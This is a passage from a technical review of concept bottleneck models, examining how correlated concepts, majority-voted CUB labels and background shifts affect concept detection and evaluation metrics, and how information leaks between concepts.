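As a remedy, Heidemann and colleagues multiplied the loss by 12 to 18 on images that contain only one of the two correlated shapes. Each detector had its own network.

| Shape | Correlated with | Correlation | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere | Torus | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| Cube | Cone | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
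| Icosphere | Torus | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% |
| Cube | Cone | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% |

In the table, raising the correlation from 0.88 to 0.94 halves the share of counterexamples, from about 6% of images to 3%, and lowers the icosphere's score by more than 20 points. Giving counterexamples extra weight recovers part of that loss, but it would have no effect at a correlation of 1, because there would be no counterexamples. Weighting is also harder to apply when many concepts are correlated, since the same image can be a counterexample for one pair and a typical case for another. Heidemann and colleagues tested it with only one correlated pair.

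### Detectors trained on unrelated concepts

A detector can depend on the wrong part of the image even when the concepts are uncorrelated. Raman and colleagues drew simple pictures with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The shape at one position gave no information about the shape at another, so the rest of the picture could not help a detector classify a shape. Networks with three to seven layers all learned to classify every shape correctly. The researchers then left one shape untouched and searched for the change to the rest of the picture that would most alter the prediction for that shape. These changes shifted predicted probabilities by at least 0.4 on average in every network, and by more than 0.9 in those with seven layers.

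This search can produce pictures unlike anything in the training data, so the result concerns deliberate manipulation more than ordinary use. By contrast, in a milder test, covering the object in question changed the seven-layer model's prediction by 0.50, while covering another object changed it by only 0.05. Raman and colleagues list these figures in a table, although its caption says that they skipped this test for the drawn pictures.

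They also varied how many combinations of concepts a model saw in training, from 25% to 100% of those in the dataset. For each concept, they compared images in which its true value was the same but other concepts differed, and recorded the largest gap between the predicted probabilities. Training on more combinations reduced this gap. With half of the combinations, the gap fell to 0.06 for the pictures with eight positions and 0.14 for both CUB and COCO. However, leaving out a combination also leaves out all of its images, so the number of training images changes too. On CUB, where each species has a single set of labels, halving the combinations removes roughly half of the species.

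Raman and colleagues repeated their masking tests on photographs with newer models, the concept embedding model (CEM) and ProbCBM. CEM represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, and ProbCBM represents it by a probability distribution over vectors. The predicted probabilities of these models changed less than the standard CBM's, whichever part was covered.

| Dataset | Model | Relevant part covered | Other part covered |
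|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Raman and colleagues see some promise in the newer designs, citing ProbCBM's larger gap between the two kinds of masking on COCO. The gap is larger as a ratio (3 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1) but smaller in absolute terms (0.016, compared with 0.049). ProbCBM's prediction for an object hardly changes when that object is masked, so the model has not become better at using the object. On CUB, the two kinds of masking have almost equal effects for every model.

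### Correlated concepts in language models

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) varied the correlation between concepts in text. The researchers used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. To correlate two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, they increased the number of sentences that had both. They looked for the concepts in the activations, or internal values, of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, which they did not retrain.

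Mueller and colleagues compared probes with sparse autoencoders. A probe is a simple classifier, trained with labels, that detects one concept from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained without labels to encode the activations as a long list of features, most of them zero, from which it can approximately reconstruct the original values. For each concept, they measured how strongly the probe's score or the best-matching autoencoder feature correlated with the true labels. Ideally, this correlation would be high and would stay level as the correlation between concepts in the training data rose.

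For probes, the match held steady up to a training correlation of about 0.5 and then deteriorated, though they still outperformed the autoencoders up to 0.9. One autoencoder design, the SSAE, held steady up to 1.0, but at a lower level than the probes reached on weakly correlated data. Mueller and colleagues note that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions. The SSAE's result at 1.0 is therefore compatible with the argument that identical labels make two concepts indistinguishable, because the SSAE makes a further assumption. It learns from the differences between the activations for paired inputs, and assumes that only a few concepts change within each pair. A concept predictor trained on single labelled photographs doesn't have such pairs to learn from.

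The probes' threshold of 0.5 is not directly comparable to the 0.9 for rendered shapes. Heidemann and colleagues counted correct yes-or-no answers, whereas Mueller and colleagues measured how closely a continuous score followed the labels. Such a score can shift towards a second concept long before any yes-or-no answer changes.

Mueller and colleagues also raised one autoencoder feature at a time and observed which concepts changed in the language model. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on the others, so a value of 1 means the two were equal. For the SSAE on Pythia-70M, the average was 0.29 when the training correlation was 0.1 and 0.50 when it was 0.9. As the correlation increased, the average rose for some other designs and fell for others. Unintended effects were therefore common even when the concepts were almost unrelated in training, similar to what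 Raman and colleagues found with drawings. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) tries to reduce such effects in image models by pushing the directions that represent different concepts towards right angles.

### Backgrounds that change at test time

Other experiments introduce a correlation in the training data and break it in the test data. In Koh and colleagues' TravelingBirds dataset, each CUB species appears against its own kind of background in the training images and a different kind in the test images. Xu and colleagues reported in 2024 that ECBM classified 58.4% of these test images correctly, compared with 51.8% for the best CBM and 37.3% for a standard network without concepts.

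The ECBM paper attributes the model's lead over the CBM on TravelingBirds to its use of the relations among concepts and classes, but the comparison cannot establish this. The CBM figures come from Koh and colleagues, who used a different image network, Inception-v3 instead of ResNet-101. ECBM was also more accurate than the CBM on ordinary CUB images, at 81.2% against 75.9%, so a large part of its lead was there before the backgrounds changed. The share of images for which ECBM predicted every concept correctly also fell, from 71.3% on ordinary CUB to 41.6% on TravelingBirds.

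TravelingBirds breaks the link between background and species, and therefore between background and each concept. It preserves the relations between concepts because every species keeps the same 112 labels. A detector that infers a yellow belly from a yellow breast is as accurate on the test set as before, and may benefit if the breast is easier to recognise against an unfamiliar background. Good results on TravelingBirds are therefore no evidence that a model can distinguish correlated concepts.

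The same is true of the coloured backgrounds in Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*. They gave each CUB species a background colour that appeared in 80% of its training images but only 30% of its shifted test images. Their model, coop-CBM, has a second output during training that predicts the class directly from the image features. They combined it with a loss that makes image features more similar when two images share a concept and closer to perpendicular when they do not.

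In a further test, they added random noise to the concept values. They divided the 200 species into groups of 20 and gave each group its own noise level, so that the amount of noise provided a clue to the class.

| Class accuracy on CUB | Ordinary images | Coloured background, 80% link | Coloured background, 30% link | Noisy concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 82.3% | 86.9% | 27.7% | – |
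| CBM, parts trained separately | 76.0% | 81.1% | 30.9% | 69.7% |
| CBM, parts trained together | 80.1% | 83.6% | 32.9% | 71.0% |
| Autoregressive CBM | 81.6% | 82.6% | 33.6% | 71.1% |
| Coop-CBM with the extra loss | 84.1% | 85.8% | 36.2% | 72.7% |

All the models relied heavily on the colour. The concept-based models did somewhat better than the standard network once the link weakened, but the margins are close to the reported variation of two to three points. The autoregressive CBM, which represents dependence between concepts, did about as well as the jointly trained CBM in both tests. This would be expected if neither test disturbs the relations between concepts.

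The noise test does not vary the correlation between concepts, because it ties the noise level to groups of species and not to another concept. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also do not make clear how the noise in the test data differs from that in training, which makes the results hard to interpret. Coop-CBM had the highest accuracy with noisy concepts, but its accuracy also fell the most compared with ordinary images, by 11.4 points against 6.3 for the separately trained CBM.

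The situation changes if the background is itself on the concept list. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) includes a test on Waterbirds, a dataset in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. Concepts such as "aquatic background" are therefore correlated with concepts that describe the bird, except in the rarer groups of images. Retraining the label head on the bird concepts alone raised accuracy in the worst-performing groups by 0.064 to 0.133. Deleting the background concepts without retraining did not work well and left the classifiers poorly calibrated. Retraining without the misleading concepts requires someone to know which ones they are, and it is not an option for breast and belly, since both are legitimate evidence of the species.

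### Birds with one feature replaced

The most direct test of correlated bird concepts is an image in which one feature contradicts the rest. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) contains 38,400 such images, for example a blue jay with a yellow crown. They cover 33 CUB species and 32 replacement features in 768 pairings, with 50 images of each. Each replacement breaks the feature's relation to both the species and the bird's other features.

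Making the images was difficult because image generators have learned the same correlations. When Bader and colleagues asked the generator FLUX for a blue jay with a yellow crown, it tended to draw an ordinary blue jay. So they generated two images in parallel from the same random noise, one of the blue jay with a yellow crown and one of "a bird with a yellow crown". At each step, they averaged the two where the generator's predictions were similar, and relaxed this link towards the end so that the images could diverge. A second AI model then checked whether each blue jay had the new feature, and the researchers kept the best 50 of 500 images per pairing. People also inspected a sample of 40 images for each feature.

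CBMs did poorly on these images. For the blue jay with a yellow crown, a CBM predicted exactly the concepts of an ordinary blue jay, including a blue crown. Bader and colleagues found the same weakness in CBMs trained on image-level labels and in several vision-language models, and conclude that such models infer concepts from the class they recognise. Difficulty with generated images does not explain the blue jay example, because the model recognised the bird well enough to reproduce all of its usual concepts. The dataset also contains only species that a separate classifier had identified in each of 20 generated images.

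The test does not show which correlation caused the error. The model may have classified the bird as a blue jay and predicted a blue crown because blue jays have one, or it may have predicted the crown's colour from the blue back and wings. Distinguishing these explanations would require a bird that the model cannot assign to a familiar species but whose back and wings are still blue.

In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) included this dataset in a broader set of tests. They report two scores, one for detecting the new feature and one for no longer reporting the old one. A model that predicts that a crown is both yellow and blue does well only on the first. They preferred these images to covering parts of a photograph because a mask can itself disturb a prediction. The models they tested included the standard CBM, the autoregressive CBM and SCBM. They found that high concept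 and class accuracy often coincided with weak grounding, meaning predictions did not depend reliably on the relevant part of the image.

Images of this kind would also be a useful test for ECBM, because its search favours combinations of concepts that were common in training. That may help it correct mistakes on TravelingBirds, but it could also change a correctly detected yellow crown to blue.

### Planted and natural correlations

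Researchers can vary a planted correlation while holding almost everything else constant. So when the icosphere became harder to recognise as its correlation with the torus rose, the correlation must have been the cause. Comparing natural CUB concepts cannot isolate the cause in this way, because strongly correlated pairs may also differ from other pairs in size, visibility or label quality.

The thresholds transfer much less well. Even for the same two shapes, the point at which accuracy fell depended on the amount of training data. In CUB, 119 pairs of concepts have a correlation above 0.6, and a detector can combine evidence from several correlated concepts, so no single coefficient measures how easily it could predict a belly concept without looking at the belly. The voted labels also let a model infer every concept from the species, however weak the pairwise correlations are. *Probing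 the Probes* (2025) finds that, even without planted correlations, accurate probes often rely heavily on features that merely accompany a concept.

Planted correlations also make every use of indirect evidence look like a mistake. In the rendered images, a torus is never a good reason to report an icosphere once the correlation is removed. But a yellow breast is legitimate evidence of the belly's color when the belly is hidden. To account for this, an experiment would have to vary whether the belly is visible as well as its correlation with the breast.

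Some natural correlations cannot be broken. Heidemann and colleagues found that "yellow underparts" and "yellow belly" are among the most strongly correlated pairs of concepts in CUB. The belly is part of the underparts, so repainting one necessarily changes the other. A model that links these two concepts has learned something about what the words mean, unlike one that links a torus to an icosphere, which has learned only how someone arranged the images.

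## Comparing learned concept relations with annotated data

Nobody has listed the correct dependencies for every pair of concepts, so researchers use annotated data as the reference. They compute one table of conditional probabilities from a model's predictions and another from the annotations, then average the absolute differences between matching entries.

### ECBM's tables for one species

Xu and colleagues compared ECBM's learned concept relations with annotated data for the black-and-white warbler, using 20 of CUB's concepts. They rounded the model's outputs to 0 or 1 and found very small errors.

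| Table | Average error |
|---|---|
| Both concepts present, given the species: p(c_k, c_j \| y) | 0.0033 |
| Class-specific: p(c_k \| c_j, y) | 0.0096 |
| Class-agnostic: p(c_k \| c_j) | 0.0017 |

The appendix plots the same tables for a standard CBM and for CEM, over all 112 concepts, but the text gives errors only for ECBM, so there are no figures for the other models to compare these with. The conference slides by Xu and colleagues also show the class-specific table only for ECBM.

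A standard CBM would probably have small errors too. If both tables cover the same images, the model's share of images with two given concepts can differ from the annotators' share by at most the sum of the model's error rates for the two concepts. Xu and colleagues' CBM got 3.6% of individual CUB concepts wrong, so the average difference is at most about 0.07. It is probably far lower, because missed concepts and false detections partly cancel out.

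An average error of 0.0033 corresponds to roughly three or four missed concepts among 600 predictions, if the species has six of the 20 concepts and the table covers 30 images, about as many as CUB's test set has per species. Missing one of the six concepts in a single image changes 11 of the 400 entries by 1/30 each, which adds about 0.0009 to the average error.

Matching tables do not guarantee correct predictions. A model that shuffled the true concept sets among the images would reproduce the class-agnostic table exactly but be wrong about most birds.

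It is also unclear which 20 concepts the figures cover. The appendix lists nine bill shapes and eleven wing colours. These appear to be the first 20 of CUB's original 312 attributes, and some, such as pink wings, are almost certainly too rare to be among the 112 the model uses. The paper's example of a strong relation in the table is between belly colour and under-tail colour, neither of which is on the appendix's list.

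The unrounded probabilities may be less accurate. Park retrained ECBM in 2026 and measured its calibration error, the average gap between a concept's predicted probability and how often the concept is present. On CUB, the gap was 3.1 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a hard CBM. On two sets of small photographs, the gap was also larger for ECBM than for the hard CBM, at 10.9 points versus 5.2 on CIFAR-10 and 12.1 versus 4.2 on CIFAR-100. ECBM's figures probably describe the values that its search returns, so the concept network's own probabilities could be better or worse calibrated.

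### Why voted labels cannot test relations within a species

CUB's voted labels are identical for every image of a species, so selecting the images with concept j leaves out either none of them or all of them. It follows that

p(c_k | c_j, y) = p(c_k | y)

wherever the left side is defined. An average over the whole table has to skip the undefined entries or assign them arbitrary values.

In Xu and colleagues' example, a Kentucky warbler's black bill cannot change the probability of a black crown. A table that assumes all concepts are independent within each species would match the annotators' table with an error of 0. The comparison can therefore penalise a model for departing from a species' usual concepts, but it cannot reward one for learning how concepts vary together within a species.

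Comparing learned concept relations with annotated data can favour the wrong model when the annotations are set by majority vote. Suppose 60% of a species' photographs show birds with a yellow breast and belly, and the other 40% show neither feature. The vote then labels every bird of that species as having both.

| Source of the table | Yellow belly | Yellow belly given yellow breast | Yellow belly given no yellow breast |
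|---|---|---|---|
| Voted labels | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Labels for each image | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Model that recognises the species and lists its usual concepts | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Model that detects both features correctly | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Model that guesses each feature at the species' rate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The model that only recognises the species matches the voted labels perfectly, while the model that detects the features disagrees with them on about 40% of the birds. The middle column cannot distinguish these two models, whichever labels are the reference, but the last column can. However, the published ECBM tables condition only on concepts that are present.

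The class-agnostic table tests dependence because concepts vary between species, but the model that lists each species' usual concepts also passes. Saralajew and colleagues point out that such a lookup can reach 100% concept accuracy on CUB if it identifies the species correctly.

Saralajew and colleagues also give reasons to think that trained models rely on something like this. Because the voted labels match the original annotations on only about 82% of image-concept pairs, a CBM that scores above 95% must often predict concepts that are typical of the species but not visible. They then trained detectors that received only a small patch of the image at a time. When trained on voted labels, these detectors used the head to predict concepts of the body, wings and tail.

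### Getting every concept right

Overall concept accuracy, the share of images for which a model predicts every concept correctly, also measures whether predictions are consistent with each other. ECBM improves most on this metric. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model using some correct concepts to fix others.

Besides CUB, they tested two datasets. Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with one list of 85 attributes for each kind. CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, with attributes labelled for each image. They used eight of these attributes. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracies.

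| Dataset | Best earlier model | ECBM | Wrong concepts per faulty image, earlier model | Wrong concepts per faulty image, ECBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 39.6% (CEM) | 71.3% | 6.5 | 10.5 |
| AwA2 | 80.3% (CBM) | 85.4% | 9.1 | 12.2 |
| CelebA | 47.3% (ProbCBM) | 47.8% | 2.0 | 1.9 |

On CUB, individual concept accuracy rose only from 96.5% to 97.3%. The main change is that ECBM makes mistakes on fewer images but gets more concepts wrong on those images. A model that assigns whole species profiles would behave this way, since it would get every concept right when it chose the right species and many wrong when it didn't.

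The gain is large on one dataset with class-level labels, moderate on the other and almost absent on CelebA, where the labels describe individual images. CelebA's concepts are also hard to infer from the class, because the class itself is hard to predict. Its 256 classes appear to be the possible combinations of eight yes-or-no attributes, and a network without concepts identified the class for only 29.1% of the images. However, CelebA also has far fewer concepts, some of which may be only weakly related, and this could contribute to the smaller gain.

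A simple lookup would do better than ECBM on this measure. Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary network without concepts, and it classified 82.6% of the bird photographs correctly. Giving each photograph the voted labels of its predicted species would get all 112 concepts right for at least 82.6% of images, compared with 71.3% for ECBM. The corresponding figures for AwA2 are 92.9% and 85.4%.

The paper's sensitivity tests also cast doubt on the explanation that ECBM uses some concepts to correct others. Xu and colleagues varied the weight of the global energy, the only term that links concepts, during the search for a prediction.

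| Weight of the global energy | Overall concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 67.9% |
| 0.001 | 67.9% |
| 0.01 (default) | 71.3% |
| 0.1 | 68.0% |
| 1 | 68.0% |

At a weight of 0.0001, the search practically ignores relations between concepts, yet ECBM keeps 28 points of its 32-point lead over CEM. Raising or lowering the weight of the class or concept energy also gave 67.9% or 68.0%. This uniform drop suggests that the default figure comes from different training runs. If so, the links between concepts may contribute almost nothing to the search. Training with the global energy could still have helped indirectly, because the concept network shares its embeddings with the global network.

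Removing the class energy network, which lets ECBM predict the class directly from the image, made little difference either. This version predicted every concept correctly for 68.0% of the images and the species correctly for 72.6%. The concept network can presumably learn which concepts go with each species by itself, since its training labels contain at most 200 different combinations of concepts.

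The most plausible explanation for the pattern of results is that much of ECBM's gain on CUB comes from recognising species profiles. Training ECBM and a standard CBM on CUB's labels for individual images would test this directly by showing how much of the gain remains.

### The probability of the true combination

Overall concept accuracy counts an image with one wrong concept the same as an image with 50, and it doesn't reflect the model's confidence. The joint negative log-likelihood, −log p(c | x), is more informative. It depends on the probability the model gave to the complete true combination of concepts, and lower values are better. Unlike the tables, it tests dependence within single images.

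Park reports this measure for LC-CBM, the latent-class model, and for several others. The last column gives LC-CBM's reduction relative to the hard CBM.

| Dataset | Concepts | Source of labels | Hard CBM | Best SCBM | LC-CBM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 112 | Vote within each species | 16.6 | 9.2 | 1.2 | 93% |
| Synthetic | 100 | Generated for each example | 98.5 | 65.1 | 53.0 | 46% |
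| CIFAR-10 | 143 | CLIP, for each image | 49.4 | 37.2 | 33.2 | 33% |
| CIFAR-100 | 892 | CLIP, for each image | 316.8 | 240.1 | 224.7 | 29% |

On CUB, a value of 16.6 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 17 million for the true combination, and 1.2 corresponds to about 1 in 3. These probabilities are geometric means over the test images. The SCBM figures are slightly too high on average because SCBM estimates its likelihood by sampling.

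As with ECBM, the improvement is by far the largest on CUB, where the voted labels make a large improvement easy. A model that ignores the photograph and gives each of the 200 species profiles a probability of 1/200 has a joint negative log-likelihood of log 200 = 5.3, much better than the 9.2 of the best SCBM. If a model instead predicts the species from the image and gives each profile the probability of its species, its joint negative log-likelihood is at most its classification loss. Most of the drop from 16.6 to 1.2 may therefore come from learning which 200 combinations exist and which species the photograph shows.

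The CIFAR results are better evidence of dependence between concepts because labels vary among images of the same class. Park also tested an independence baseline, a version of LC-CBM with a single latent class, which makes its concepts independent given the image.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard CBM | 49.4 | 316.8 |
| LC-CBM, 1 latent class | 44.0 | 304.7 |
| LC-CBM, 10 latent classes | 36.3 | 245.9 |
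| LC-CBM, 200 latent classes | 33.2 | 224.7 |

The first two models treat concepts as independent, so the difference between them must come from other choices in design or training. On CIFAR-10, that difference accounts for 5.4 of the total improvement of 16.2, and the latent classes account for the other 10.8. On CIFAR-100, the latent classes account for 80 of the 92. Individual concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 86.2% to 86.5% as the number of latent classes increased from 1 to 200, even though the joint measure changed greatly.

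However, a language model wrote the list of CIFAR concepts, and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, supplied the labels without human annotation. Park notes that CLIP may not reflect what an individual photograph shows. If CLIP recognises a ship and raises its scores for every nautical concept, LC-CBM will also learn the resulting relations between those concepts. Its likelihood then measures how well it matches CLIP's scoring patterns as well as the contents of the photographs.

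### Comparing concept vectors

The comparisons so far use a model's predictions. In their 2024 study of relationships between concepts, Raman and colleagues examine its internal representations instead. They give each concept a vector and test whether related concepts have similar vectors, so that "yellow head" lies closer to "yellow neck" than to "green tail". They obtain the vectors in four ways:

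- TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) trains a linear classifier on a network's internal activations to recognise the concept. The classifier's direction is the vector. Here, each concept's comparison images came from three other concepts chosen at random.
- For CEM, they average the concept's embedding over all training images that have the concept.
- Concept2Vec learns vectors from which labels occur together, much as the language tool word2vec learns vectors for words.
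- The label vector is simply the concept's list of zeros and ones across the training images. It serves as the reference.

Only the first two reflect what a network has learned from images. The other two use annotations alone.

To compare two sets of vectors, B and B′, they find each concept's t nearest neighbours in both sets and measure the overlap:

distance(B, B′) = 1 − (1/K) Σ_k |N(v_k) ∩ N(v′_k)| / t

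Here N(v_k) is the group of t concepts nearest to concept k. With t = 3, the nearest neighbours of "yellow belly" might be yellow breast, yellow throat and yellow underparts in one set, and yellow breast, yellow throat and olive back in the other. The overlap for this concept is 2/3. Raman and colleagues use t = 3, except for coloured digits, where they use t = 1.

They build four measures from this distance. Stability is the overlap between vectors from training runs with different random seeds. Robustness is the overlap after they flip 1% of the labels and add mild noise to the images. Responsiveness is the distance after they replace all labels and images with random ones, so a high value means the neighbours change when the data become meaningless.

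Faithfulness compares the concept vectors with a second set of vectors that describe each concept's association with the classes. To compute the second set, the program compares a separately trained model's class predictions on images with and without each concept. Two concepts count as similar if they are associated with the same classes, as when a white body and a white head both suggest a pigeon. This similarity is close to the class-agnostic relation, but it is not a conditional probability. The formula also sums predictions instead of averaging them, so a concept's frequency affects the result.

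The four datasets are coloured digits, simple drawn shapes (dSprites), CUB, and chest X-rays (CheXpert). The "chance" column gives the overlap expected from picking neighbours at random.

| Dataset and measure | TCAV | CEM | Concept2Vec | Labels | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, stability | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Digits, robustness | 0.12 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Digits, faithfulness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
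| dSprites, stability | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.00 | – |
| dSprites, robustness | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.19 | – |
| dSprites, faithfulness | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.50 | – |
| CUB, stability | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| CUB, robustness | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| CUB, faithfulness | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| CheXpert, stability | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| CheXpert, robustness | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
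| CheXpert, faithfulness | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

On CUB, the neighbours of a concept's TCAV or CEM vector are no more alike across training runs than random choices would be. A user looking for related concepts in these vectors would find different ones after every run. For TCAV, this may be partly because the comparison concepts are chosen at random.

Some of the other scores are less informative. Label vectors score perfectly for stability because they do not depend on a training run. All four kinds of vector score at least 0.97 for responsiveness on CUB, but vectors drawn at random each time would too. On dSprites, even the label vectors score only 0.19 for robustness. Raman and colleagues attribute the low scores there to weakly correlated concepts, which leave few strong relations to find.

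The coloured digits are the simplest test. Each digit always has its own colour, so "digit 2" and "colour 2" have identical labels, and each should be the other's nearest neighbour. TCAV, Concept2Vec and the labels recovered every pair. CEM gave the wrong neighbour for 13% of the concepts on average, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Two perfect runs and one with 40% wrong could produce that spread, so the average does not describe a typical run.

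Raman and colleagues conclude that CEM fails to capture even simple relations. Their result supports this conclusion for the distances between CEM's embeddings, but not necessarily for its predictions. CEM computes each concept's embeddings with separate weights, and its training objective does not directly require concepts that occur together to have similar embeddings. The model could therefore predict "digit 2" and "colour 2" together in every image, giving the correct conditional probability of 1, while their embeddings are far apart.

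In another experiment in the same paper, Raman and colleagues varied how often the digit and colour agreed, from 0% to 100% of images. CEM's concept and class accuracy rose with the agreement, which they attribute to its ability to infer the digit from the colour. A model can evidently use a relation that its embedding distances do not reflect. The distances still matter when they are used directly, as Raman and colleagues do to fill in unknown concepts after a correction.

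The label vectors can also be a misleading reference, depending on the distance measure. With Euclidean distance, two vectors are close if they agree on most images, including images in which both concepts are absent. Two rare bill shapes that never occur together can therefore be neighbours, although the conditional probability of one given the other is 0. Cosine similarity avoids this because it is 0 for concepts that never occur together. Raman and colleagues found that the two distances gave fairly similar neighbours overall.

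The purity score of Alshami and colleagues measures how well each annotated concept matches every predicted concept, and subtracts the second-best match from the best. A large gap is meant to show that only one detector represents the concept. But if two concepts always agree in the annotations, perfect detectors for both will match each of them equally well, and the gap will be 0. The score can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the score that the true labels would receive.

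### What a better comparison needs

The comparison requires concept labels for each image. CUB's original annotations include these, but they contain the noise that led Koh and colleagues to use a majority vote within each class. Random labeling errors make relations between concepts look weaker than they are. Suppose half the birds of a species have both a yellow breast and a yellow belly, and the other half have neither. The true p(belly | breast, y) is 1, but if annotators independently get 10% of the labels wrong, the value calculated from the annotations is 0.82. A model's correct estimate of 1 then appears to be off by 0.18.

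Annotators can also make the same substitution as the models. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph in which only the bird's head is visible, but the worker marked concepts of the body and tail. A relation in the annotations may therefore reflect what the worker expected. Restricting the table to labels that workers marked as definite helps, but it keeps only about 55% of image-concept pairs. If certainty about one concept were independent of certainty about another, both labels would be definite for about 30% of images.

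*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) shows how to handle visibility on a small scale. For a study with human participants, the researchers chose two similar species, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow, and six concepts that differ between them. They excluded concepts open to subjective judgement, such as the bird's main colour, and kept only photographs that clearly showed every relevant body part, so participants could check each concept. The labels still came from the species, so this selection alone would not provide variation within each species.

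That variation is the second requirement. Species in which sexes or ages differ, such as the orchard oriole, are suitable because several features change together. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* warns that removing such differences by majority vote can make a model less fair, since less common members of a class receive labels that do not describe them. The comparison should group images by their true species. Grouping them by predicted species would drop unusual birds that the model had assigned to other species, making its concepts look more consistent than they are.

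Estimating p(c_k | c_j, y) also takes many images. CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so a concept c_j present in half of them leaves about 30 for the estimate. For a probability near 0.5, the standard error is then 0.09, and reducing it to 0.03 would take about 280 photographs of that species with concept c_j. The average error of 0.0096 in ECBM's class-specific table is far below the sampling error that a table with real variation would have.

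Raman and colleagues prove a more general result about the class-agnostic table. They show that the annotators' estimate of every p(c_k | c_j) approaches its true value as the number of images n grows. The printed condition on n lacks a minus sign, so any number of images would satisfy it. With the sign corrected, it reads

n > −(3 / (ε²θ)) ln(1 − (1 − δ)^(1/K²))

where ε is the allowed relative error, δ is the allowed probability of exceeding it, and θ is the smallest conditional probability in the table. If any two concepts exclude each other, θ is 0 and the formula gives no finite number. For CUB, the standard errors of individual entries are therefore a more useful guide.

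The third requirement is an independence baseline. For the class-specific table, the baseline replaces p(c_k | c_j, y) with the annotators' p(c_k | y). The model's score is then

1 − (model's error / baseline's error)

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that the model is no closer to the annotations than the baseline, a table with no dependence within the species. In the example where 60% of the birds have both yellow features, the baseline's error is 0.4 for birds with a yellow breast and 0.6 for the others. On the voted labels, the baseline's error is 0, so the score is undefined.

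The baseline for joint likelihood can be the product of the model's own probabilities for each concept, which is the likelihood it would have if the concepts were independent given the image. The difference between this baseline and the model's actual joint likelihood measures only the benefit of the dependence it has learned, not any improvement in predicting individual concepts. Even a comparison with an LC-CBM that has one latent class does not fully isolate this benefit, because that model is trained separately.

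A useful second baseline would predict the species and look up that species' concepts, since this method passes every test on voted labels. Per-image labels would reveal its errors wherever birds of one species differ. For species whose members all look alike, the comparison needs images of birds that differ from the species' usual concepts, such as the artificial birds of Bader and colleagues.

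## Measuring information that leaks from one concept into another

A soft concept value can carry information beyond whether its concept is present. Suppose a detector outputs 0.99 for "yellow belly" when a bird's belly and breast are both yellow, 0.80 when only the belly is, 0.20 when only the breast is, and 0.01 when neither is. The value then also reveals whether the breast is yellow. Rounding it gives the right answer for the belly in every photograph, so a table of conditional probabilities based on rounded outputs would miss this extra information. Researchers call this information leakage. To measure it, they have to subtract the information that the true labels of related concepts already share.

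### Legitimate and excess information

Mutual information, written I(A; B), is the average amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Two unrelated properties share 0 bits, while two that always agree share 1 bit if each is present half the time.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, uses this quantity to define two kinds of leakage. Let Ĉ_i be the model's representation of concept i, C_i its true label, and Y the class. Inter-concept leakage means that the representation of one concept reveals more about another concept than its true label does:

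I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

Task leakage means that it reveals more about the class than its true label does:

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

In each case, the right-hand side is the legitimate part. Suppose half of all birds have a yellow breast, half have a yellow belly, and the two labels agree in 76% of images. The labels then share 0.2 bits of information. If the model's yes-or-no output for the belly agrees with the true breast label in 92% of images, the output shares 0.6 bits with that label. Of these, 0.2 bits are legitimate and 0.4 are leakage.

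A yes-or-no output that leaks this much must get some predictions wrong. The output matches the breast label in 92% of images, but the true belly label does so in only 76%, so at least 16% of the belly predictions must be wrong. The soft detector with four output values leaks twice as much, but its predictions are all correct after rounding.

The definition can also count sound inference as leakage. Suppose a leaf hides the belly in every photograph but leaves the breast in view. The best possible estimate of the probability that the belly is yellow is then 0.76 for birds with a yellow breast and 0.24 for the others. These estimates are correct, but they fully reveal whether the breast is yellow because they differ between the two groups.

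| Output for "yellow belly" | Bits shared with the breast label | Excess over the true labels |
|---|---|---|
| True belly label | 0.2 | 0 |
| Yes-or-no output that matches the breast in 92% of images | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Soft output with four values, belly in view | 1.0 | 0.8 |
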